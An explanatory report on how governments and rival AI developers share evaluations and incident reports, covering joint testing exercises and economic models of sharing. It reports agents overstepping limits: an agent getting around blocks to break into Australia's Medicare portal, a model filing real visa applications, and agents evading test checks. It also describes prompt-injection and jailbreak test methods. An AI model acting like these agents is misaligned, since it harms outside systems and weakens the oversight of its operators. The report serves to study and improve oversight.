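# Sharing AI evaluations and incident reports across countries and competing developers

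## What does it mean to share AI testing and incident reports across borders?

Several governments and competing AI developers now test advanced AI models together and warn each other of failures, or have promised to. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a system that chooses its own steps to complete a task) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The American company OpenAI had built the agent and was running it internally. OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the break-in on 10 September, almost twelve weeks later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

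Australia could have used two kinds of information sooner: a report of the Medicare breach and results from tests of the OpenAI agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent met blocks and found a way around them (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). A test before the breach might have shown that tendency.

### Basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Pre-deployment testing means evaluation by someone outside the developer before the model is released. The outsider is often an AI safety institute, which here means any government body that evaluates advanced models, whatever its official name. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for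 Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

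An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted beyond its authorisation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 in which American agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target, from what they call control incidents, where the AI system is the source. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits or the human oversight that its operator had put in place. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the developer notices any effect. The agencies exclude cases in which an adversary directed the action, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads.

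The definition of an incident matters because it determines which events get reported. In October 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. This looks very much like a control incident, but a rule that covered only break-ins or proven harm would miss it. The Medicare breach appears to fit both categories, because an agent was the source and a government portal was the target.

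### What the parties can share

Three things can pass between the parties: tests and their results, places to test, and reports of failures.

Much of the Network's work concerns the tests. Its first best-practice guide covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full capabilities, and keep logs, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI. The guide also covers comparability. Two institutes may run the same model with different settings, or score its answers by different rules, and reach different verdicts, which makes it hard for either to use the other's results.

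Test results are easier to share than test questions. A model can learn the answers to a widely circulated test, and a high score then means little. Scale AI kept the data for its chemistry test, a set of 600 questions developed with CAISSI, out of circulation for this reason, as FedScoop reported. Some questions are also dangerous to release. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold datasets on chemical, biological or cyber weapons and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Governments and companies took a similar approach in the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). "Sharing an evaluation"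 can therefore mean sharing the questions, the protocol, the score or only the general finding, and a promise that doesn't specify which may commit the parties to very little.

Where a model is tested matters because anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. A developer therefore has good reason not to send the weights to a foreign agency, let alone to a competitor. The parties can instead use a shared facility, a site or computing environment where several of them can evaluate models under common rules. A testing zone is a legal arrangement that defines a physical or digital space where people may try out systems under agreed rules and supervision. It is usually called a regulatory sandbox if a regulator runs and supervises it, and perhaps relaxes or clarifies certain rules for the trial. Governments can also avoid needing a common place to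 test through mutual recognition, an agreement that a test or audit done in one jurisdiction counts in another.

Countries without their own institutes also have an interest in sharing. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed the statement "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" ("frontier" models are the most advanced ones). The leaders asked, among other things, that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation capabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

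A report of a failure can do more damage to the party that shares it than a test score can. As Hoefer points out, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and that information would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. One way to reduce this risk is a clearing house, a neutral body that receives reports, removes identifying details and passes the lessons on. Another is a safe harbour, a legal promise that prevents or limits the use of information against a party that reported it in good faith. For the most serious cases, the parties need an escalation threshold, the agreed point at which one authority must pass an incident to another authority or government.

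But outsiders cannot check information that is kept confidential. In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents. They want the registry to become public eventually, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

### Who shares with whom

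The same piece of information can be harmless in one relationship and costly in another, so it helps to keep four pairings apart.

A developer that shares test results or incident reports with another developer risks helping a competitor, and both companies risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts what competing firms can agree to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had to build legal and technical safeguards against both risks before its members could exchange warnings.

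Developers that share information with a government mainly fear being penalized for it. But a government, unlike a competitor, can require them to share. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

Allied governments have less reason to fear each other, and in the Network they have started by sharing the least sensitive material, which is measurement methods. They still depend on what developers let them see.

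A government that warns a rival about an AI incident has to overcome the rival's suspicion that the incident was an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He was commenting on the channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up.

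Some arrangements fall into more than one of these categories. Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, so it covers dealings among developers, among governments and between the two.

### Why one country cannot do the work alone

A few countries build the most capable models, and people in most countries use them. All six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement are American or belong to American groups. For most governments, then, the developer, its engineers and its records are under another country's law. The evidence in the Medicare case was divided this way. OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing its internal records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australia had the portal, but its systems had not detected the breach.

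Competition also splits the evidence among companies. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed external systems, as Jose and Thomas noted. Each company can study its own incidents in detail but knows mostly what the others choose to publish about theirs. If one company's agent works its way around a block, its engineers cannot easily tell whether the behaviour is a quirk of that model or common among similar agents. Hoefer argues that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, while a collection of them starts to reveal patterns. Even the United States, home to most of these companies, could not assemble a complete collection alone, because it lacks the records of Chinese developers and of the foreign organisations whose systems the agents entered.

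Not everyone thinks new international arrangements are needed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October 2026 that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. This is plausible up to a point, because the EU's market is large enough that it can set conditions for any developer that wants to sell there. Smaller countries have much less leverage, and a report that a company files with the EU does not automatically reach the Australian government. The Medicare agent was also an internal system, not a product on sale in Australia, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A law that covers products on the market may be hard to apply to such a system.

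### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people in this field often use interchangeably.

Information sharing is an ongoing, two-way exchange among developers, researchers and governments. They share findings and lessons before anything in particular has gone wrong, largely because they trust each other. Incident reporting is one-way and begins with a specific event that meets set criteria. The developer formally notifies a designated authority, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage in real time. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead most of it, with outside help in serious cases.

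OpenAI's email to Australia doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. It went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, so it was more like a stranger's bug report than a formal notification to an authority that was expecting one.

The Forum insists on the distinction for practical reasons. If taking part in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will limit what they tell the group. If reporting deadlines are set as if companies have already found the root cause, the authority will get unreliable early reports. A duty to report also doesn't give the authority the staff to act on the reports.

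The distinction becomes contentious for near misses. The Forum holds that voluntary sharing generally suits them better, since a broad legal duty would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones and discourage early warnings. GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses, according to Hoefer. The Forum's preference calls for some caution because it represents companies that would have to file the reports, but its concern about volume is fair. The American guidance of October 2026 takes a middle course, with channels for developers to report near misses voluntarily to federal agencies.

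### The main arrangements in early December 2026

| Arrangement | Participants | What they share | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network (2024) | Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Evaluation methods and best practice | No; members publish guidance (AISI) |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Voluntary, with limits on how recipients may use the information (Frontier Model Forum) |
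| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models; the European Commission | Reports of serious incidents | Yes, as EU law |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 22 political leaders | Proposed: common standards and a system for sharing incident reports | No (Hindustan Times) |
| US–China incident channel and AI dialogue (September 2026) | The two governments | Notice of incidents; views on risks and benefits | A leaders' agreement, with details still open in mid-November (The Straits Times) |
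| White House accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Commitments to safety measures | No formal enforcement (Report) |
| US disclosure demand (October 2026) | AI developers; the Super Intelligence Force | Incidents, including breaches and hacks | The task force says "must"; in mid-October it assigned an official to design the process (Hoefer) |
| US incident practices (October 2026) | AI developers; three federal agencies | Control incidents and near misses | No (Hoefer) |
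| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six governments, ten companies | Evaluation results and early warnings | Enforcement unclear (BetaKit) |

Only one entry is plainly legally binding, and it applies within a single legal system. All sharing between governments rests on promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. Parties may still keep a promise that carries no penalty if they benefit from doing so. The Frontier Model Forum says that information shared in the first year of its agreement led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but the Forum is assessing its own scheme.

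## Why would rivals share, and when does it pay to hold back?

A party that has promised to report its incidents, and faces no legal penalty if it doesn't, has to weigh the immediate harm of reporting against what it would lose if the others found out it had withheld a report and stopped sharing with it. A small repeated game makes that comparison exact. The game is an illustration original to this report and its numbers are invented, so the thresholds matter less than what raises or lowers them.

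### A game of sharing and withholding

Two rival developers or governments each have one incident per round and decide whether to report it to the other. A report is worth b to the rival that receives it, because the rival can fix the same weakness in its own systems. The sharer loses C = c + kb by reporting, where c is the legal and reputational loss, such as a lawsuit or a lost customer, and kb is the competitive loss. The sharer loses a fraction k of the rival's gain because the two compete.

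If there is only one round, each party does better by withholding, whatever the other does. If the other shares, a party gets b by withholding and only b − C by sharing. But if both withhold, both get nothing, which is worse for each than mutual sharing as long as C is smaller than b. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeating the exchange can change the outcome. Suppose the rival detects withholding with probability p in each round, and a party caught withholding receives nothing from the next round on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low if the party is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will continue.

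Withholding once saves C. With probability p it also forfeits every later round of mutual sharing. Each of those rounds is worth b − C, and together they are worth δ(b − C)/(1 − δ) today. Sharing therefore lasts only if

C ≤ pδ(b − C)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ C / (C + p(b − C)).

The same condition applies to a party that plans to withhold in every round until it gets caught. With b = 10 and c = 4, the lowest weight on the future that sustains sharing is as follows.

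| Fraction of rival's gain lost (k) | Cost of sharing (C) | Threshold with certain detection (p = 1) | Threshold with detection one time in five (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 10 | Sharing never pays | Sharing never pays |

If δ reflects only the chance that the arrangement survives to another round, a threshold of 0.77 means the parties must expect a little over four rounds on average, and 0.92 means almost thirteen, or more than three years at one round per quarter. At k = 0.6 the loss from sharing cancels the whole benefit, so exclusion takes away nothing of value and even certain detection makes no difference.

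### What institutions can change

A safe harbour or anonymity lowers c, and an audit of a party's records raises p. With k = 0.3 and weak detection, the threshold is 0.92. A safe harbour that cuts c from 4 to 1 lowers it to 0.77, an audit that makes detection certain lowers it to 0.70, and the two together lower it to 0.40. When competition is fiercer, at k = 0.6, an audit alone achieves nothing, but the same cut in c makes sharing worthwhile again for a patient party, so legal protection has to come first.

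Anonymity may lower p as well as c, because if members cannot see who sent a report, they also cannot see who never sends any. Suppose again that k = 0.3, and that anonymity cuts c from 4 to 1 and p from 1 to 0.2. The threshold then rises from 0.70 to 0.77, which makes sharing harder to sustain. A clearing house that knows the senders but hides them from the other members can avoid this, which is part of the appeal of confidential reporting bodies.

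The competitive fraction k is harder to reduce by law. The parties can lower it by limiting what recipients may do with a report, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does, or by removing details that would help a rival's product more than its safety. Making reports more useful also helps, because the fixed cost c is a smaller share of a larger benefit b, but C as a share of b can never fall below k.

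### Where the game is too simple

Every round in the game has the same payoffs, but real incidents differ enormously. A party with δ = 0.9 that normally loses 4 by sharing and gains 10 in return has a future in the arrangement worth 54. If its rival detects concealment only one time in five, the expected loss from exclusion is just 10.8. The party will report ordinary incidents and hide any that it would lose more than 10.8 by reporting. An arrangement could therefore handle minor incidents well for years and then fail on the most important one. Large events are usually harder to hide, but a serious failure inside a developer's systems may be invisible from outside. After a catastrophe, there may also be no later round in which to punish anyone.

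Catastrophic risk can also be a reason to share. If a rival's accident would hurt the sharer too, a warning protects both of them, but the game does not include this benefit.

The parties may also be unequal. Suppose the leader's reports are worth 10 and the laggard's 6, with c = 4 and k = 0.3. The leader loses 7 by sharing and gains 6, so it leaves however good the detection is. The laggard loses 5.8 and gains 10, so it would like to stay. To keep the leader in, the laggard has to offer something other than reports. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses one such trade, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. The pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side does better by keeping it. Where technological pre-eminence is very valuable, whether the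 rivals can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

Detection is also imperfect. In *Inter-Temporal Incentives in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, Naghizadeh and Liu proposed the same basic remedy as the game above for firms that share cybersecurity information, making future cooperation depend on past behaviour. In *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), they extended it from two firms to many, with a public rating system that monitors members imperfectly. Firms can still cooperate if they are patient enough. But the system may wrongly rate an honest firm as a defector, and permanent exclusion would then end a useful partnership over an error. Temporary suspension is more forgiving, but it is a weaker threat.

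### The economics of sharing security information

Cybersecurity is the closest field with a worked-out theory of information sharing between rivals. In 1998 the US government began encouraging companies to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), industry bodies through which they could warn each other about computer breaches. Economists then asked whether companies would use them.

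Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect a set of confidential data. A firm's chance of a breach depends on its own security spending and on how much of the other firm's security knowledge it receives. Each firm chooses its spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. The three assumed that neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach and that a firm loses nothing by sharing its knowledge, so c and k in the game above are both zero.

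Even so, if the firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change alone) is for both to share nothing. The more one firm shares, the less the other needs to spend on its own security, and the less knowledge it can then offer in return. This is free-riding, a different problem from competitive harm or lawsuits, and a safe harbour would not address it.

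If an outside body enforces sharing, both firms' total costs fall, but their security does not necessarily improve. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that stands to lose 100 in a breach cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once its partner shares, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.00185 to 0.00194. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than the extra risk adds to its expected losses. This is a serious caveat for AI, because much of the harm from an incident may fall on outsiders, as it did on Australia in the Medicare case, and a developer that counts only its own losses might respond to shared lessons by spending less on safety.

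Gordon and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, charging each member for the others' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under ideal behaviour. Each firm would then have a reason to minimise everyone's costs. But the sharing body would have to verify every loss and, in the form they analysed, know how each member's spending affects its risk. AI developers seem unlikely to agree to that. Their evidence on real behaviour was thin but discouraging. In a 2002 survey, about 48 percent of those who answered a question about whom their company notified after a security incident said it told no one, and fewer than 10 percent of those surveyed notified an ISAC. These figures fit the theory, but fear of bad publicity could explain them equally well.

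In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result by including customers in the model. Two firms selling similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set prices. Sharing can hurt the firm that shares, because leaked details of a breach drive customers away. Sharing also helps the rival by lowering its security costs and reassuring its customers that the firms are cooperating against attacks.

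In this model, close competitors share the most, provided that one firm's security investment does not take too many customers from the other. A firm with more confident customers can charge more, and when its rival raises prices, the firm that shares can raise its own. Sharing therefore softens price competition, which matters most to firms whose products are nearly interchangeable. If one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. Larger firms share more because they spread the benefit over more sales. A firm that moves first shares more than it would if both chose at the same time, because it knows the other will follow.

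All of this depends on the reassurance effect. If a rival's sharing instead puts off a firm's customers, the only symmetric equilibrium is no sharing. The incentive to share also weakens if the shared knowledge lowers the rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then cut its prices. A technique that made safeguards cheaper to run on each query to an AI model would lower costs in this way. Even in favourable conditions, firms acting independently share less than is best for the industry, and the best level for society is higher still. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour coordination on security, but warn that firms might use the meetings to collude on prices, in breach of antitrust law.

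The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how sharing affects sales, and neither tested its assumptions on real firms. For AI, it would help to know whether customers trust every developer more when one discloses a failure, or move to a competitor. If they move, k is high and the game gives a poor outlook for sharing. Price competition may also be the wrong model if developers mostly compete to be first.

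### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Models of technology races deal with a different kind of information, which is how capable each competitor is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. A winner with precautions of 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

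"Racing to the Precipice" compares the risk of disaster in an AI race when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, when each knows only its own, and when each knows everyone's. For two teams that each consider losing to the other as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the model puts the risk at zero, 33 percent and 42 percent respectively when μ = 2. When μ = 4, which makes capability matter more to winning and skimping on safety matter less, the risks are zero, 8 percent and 23 percent.

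When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens much more often than every team being weak. But public information can be safer than private when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to reach an agreement to end the race.

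In their model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−mL)), where L is its lead in performance (capability minus precautions), e is about 2.718 and m is what they call decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the earlier model.

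Open information leads states to compete less when they find they are far apart, but to cut corners when they find they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In the reported simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous condition when m, which measures how decisive the race is, reaches about 6. At that value, a state has roughly a 65 percent chance of winning if its lead is one tenth of what it could gain by dropping all precautions. The threshold would change with other parameters, and nobody has measured m for AI.

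The paper illustrates the argument with Cold War history. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the build-up. This is only partly convincing, because the United States learned the truth in 1961 and still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Their example of the opposite effect is the satellite Sputnik. It showed the United States that a close rival had just overtaken it, and led President Eisenhower to speed up a programme he had given low priority. These cases show that both effects can occur, but not how often, because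 the paper's four examples (the others are the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and South Africa's secret bomb) were hand-picked.

In the basic model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. When they made the risk depend on the loser's precautions as well, both states invested less in safety and the risk rose. This version seems closer to current AI development, in which any developer's agent can cause an incident during internal use. They treat the amount of information as given, and the states in their model cannot choose to disclose information or make agreements. The model can therefore be used to compare a more open race with a more secret one, but not to predict whether a sharing agreement would hold.

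Helping a laggard can also be risky. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial competitor uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A report with enough technical detail to close the gap might lead the laggard to use the technology sooner.

### What each kind of information gives away

These race models' result concerns capability, so none of them implies that warning a rival about a failure is dangerous. Test methods, test results and incident reports reveal very different amounts about capability.

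Hazardous questions aside, a test method can reveal almost nothing about any particular model. It creates little legal exposure, and a rival that adopts it gains no obvious commercial lead, so c and k are both small. This may explain why the institutes in the Network began with test methods. The main obstacle, which Gordon and his co-authors identified, is that good tests are expensive to develop and every member would prefer that another paid for them.

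Test results come closest to the information in the race models. A precise score shows a rival how far ahead or behind it is. If the two are close and the race is decisive, publishing the score could encourage both to cut corners. If the rival wrongly believes it is far behind, the same score could reassure it. A coarser result, such as a statement that a model has crossed an agreed danger level or that its safeguards failed a standard test, avoids some of this difficulty because it conveys the risk without giving the exact gap. But the recipient must be able to believe the result, and parties have reasons to hide their strength and also to exaggerate it, as Khrushchev did with his missiles.

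An incident report usually has the highest c, and it may also reveal capability. When OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare breach, it also revealed something about what its internal agent could do. Much of the value to a rival comes from learning how the failure happened and how to prevent it, and much less from learning which model was involved or how well that model performs at other tasks. A report that explains the failure but leaves out those details about the model preserves most of b while lowering k. This is not always possible, since engineers may need to know how capable an agent was to judge whether their own could do the same.

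## How do governments test a model together?

The Network's members have practised their test methods mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This made it easier to take part, because developers had few secrets to hand over and no government had to reveal what it knew about an unreleased system. Between November 2024 and July 2025 the members published three joint exercises. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones they tested, so the scores are out of date, but the exercises still help explain why competent teams can test the same model and disagree.

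| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Test material | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (November 2024) | Llama-3.1 405B | 14, on one of the three benchmarks | Three public benchmarks | US, UK, Singapore |
| Multilingual safety (February 2025) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | 699 prompts in the full set | Singapore; Japan and Australia each reran one language |
| Agents: leakage and fraud (July 2025) | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
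| Agents: cybersecurity (July 2025) | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | 119 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

### One maths test, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the passage, to check whether the model makes one up. MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

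On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore measured 89.9 percent accuracy, the UK 94.8 percent and the United States 96.4 percent.

To find out why, the teams exchanged their code and the model's full answers, and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to two settings that would rarely be reported with a headline result. One was the token limit, which caps the length of an answer (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A model that reasons at length can reach the cap before it states its answer. The other was output parsing, the rule a script uses to find the final answer in the text. If the model writes a correct answer in a format the script doesn't recognize, the script marks it wrong. Once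 the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, and its gap with the American score shrank from 6.5 points to 0.2, although the model had not changed.

The scores on SQuAD2.0 differed even more, but here the institutes had chosen to write different prompts. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore used basic instructions with four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The UK used basic instructions with no examples, and it scored 73.3. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would see. To partly address this, the institutes reported a range of results across prompting strategies. They also discussed registering their methods before a test and agreeing on how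 to report negative results.

The pilot ran on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, because the Network wanted to learn how to make testing toolkits compatible. A test written for one platform has limited use for a partner who runs the other, unless both handle prompts, limits and scoring the same way.

Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, which may have lowered the model's scores. The members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

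### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

Native speakers did much of the work in the next exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot and sent out the models' answers with a scoring guide. Each institute then scored the answers in one to three languages. The UK led a separate strand on cybersecurity, to which France contributed one of its internal benchmarks.

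On average, human reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. The exception was privacy, which the models protected less well in English than in the best-performing other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

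The institutes also wanted to know whether a third AI model could score the answers, because human review is slow and expensive. This judge model disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0 percent). In the most common type of disagreement, the judge model accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. When asked for the password, it declined but added that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge model scored the secret as kept.

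Some of the judge's errors depended on the language. In Farsi it missed refusals unless they came at the start of an answer, and Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. If an institute used this judge to compare refusal rates in Farsi and English, the comparison would partly reflect the judge's errors.

Translation caused a different problem, because the Canadian institute had the Cantonese prompts translated for readers in Hong Kong but scored the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for misuse. An institute in a country with a longer copyright term could have scored the same answer the other way. The models also rarely replied fully in Cantonese, and one answered half the prompts in English.

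### When the model can act

The July 2025 exercise shifted from testing models' answers to testing their actions. All nine Network members other than the United States took part, and the results came out alongside a Network meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests Singapore led for leakage of sensitive information and for fraud. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment function, and chose which tools to use. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group tested judgment, for example by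 asking the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. Human reviewers and two judge models then graded the full record of each agent's actions as a pass or a fail.

The larger, closed model passed 46 percent of tasks on average across the nine languages, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23 percent. Even the best results for a single type of risk reached only about 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the multilingual exercise. This gap reflects incompetence as well as unsafe conduct, because refusing a harmless task counted as a fail, and in the group that tested judgment, so did failing to operate the tools. In English, the agents failed to complete about 30 percent of the benign tasks. Each language had 156 tasks, each run only once, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

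The judge models did worse than in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks were different. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human reviewers failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the crime was incomplete. Two institutes that used different judges could easily publish different pass rates from the same records. Institutes can also word the judge's instructions differently. The standard version asked the judge to work out whether each task was malicious, which the institutes already knew, so France tried a version without this step.

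Translation also became harder, because the institutes now had to translate software. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and make the agent look incapable when the test was faulty. The agents also sometimes noticed that the tools were simulated. One made up an identity and applied for a US Social Security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". If agents behave differently when they recognise a test, the results are a poor guide to their behaviour in real use. More realistic tools would help.

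### Settings that mattered and settings that didn't

The cybersecurity strand, led by the UK, came closest to a controlled experiment on reproducibility. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They used 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The three teams first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then changed one setting at a time. They used the US institute's implementation of Cybench, although the United States did not take part.

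The choice of benchmark mattered by far the most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5 percent of the Intercode puzzles but only 10.5 percent of those in Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5 percent on Intercode and 8.2 percent on Cybench. Changing the instructions had no significant effect on success. Neither did removing one tool, because the agents found ways around it, for instance by running Python commands through a different program. But these workarounds used far more tokens, which success rates don't measure. On Intercode, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens without its Python tool.

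Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success rate and left Model F's unchanged. UK AISI's summary of the work, *International joint testing exercise*, gives the two models' results the other way round, so one of the two accounts must have swapped the labels. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes. Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. UK AISI warns that more capable models may make better use of a higher limit, and recommends checking before each full test where extra tokens stop helping.

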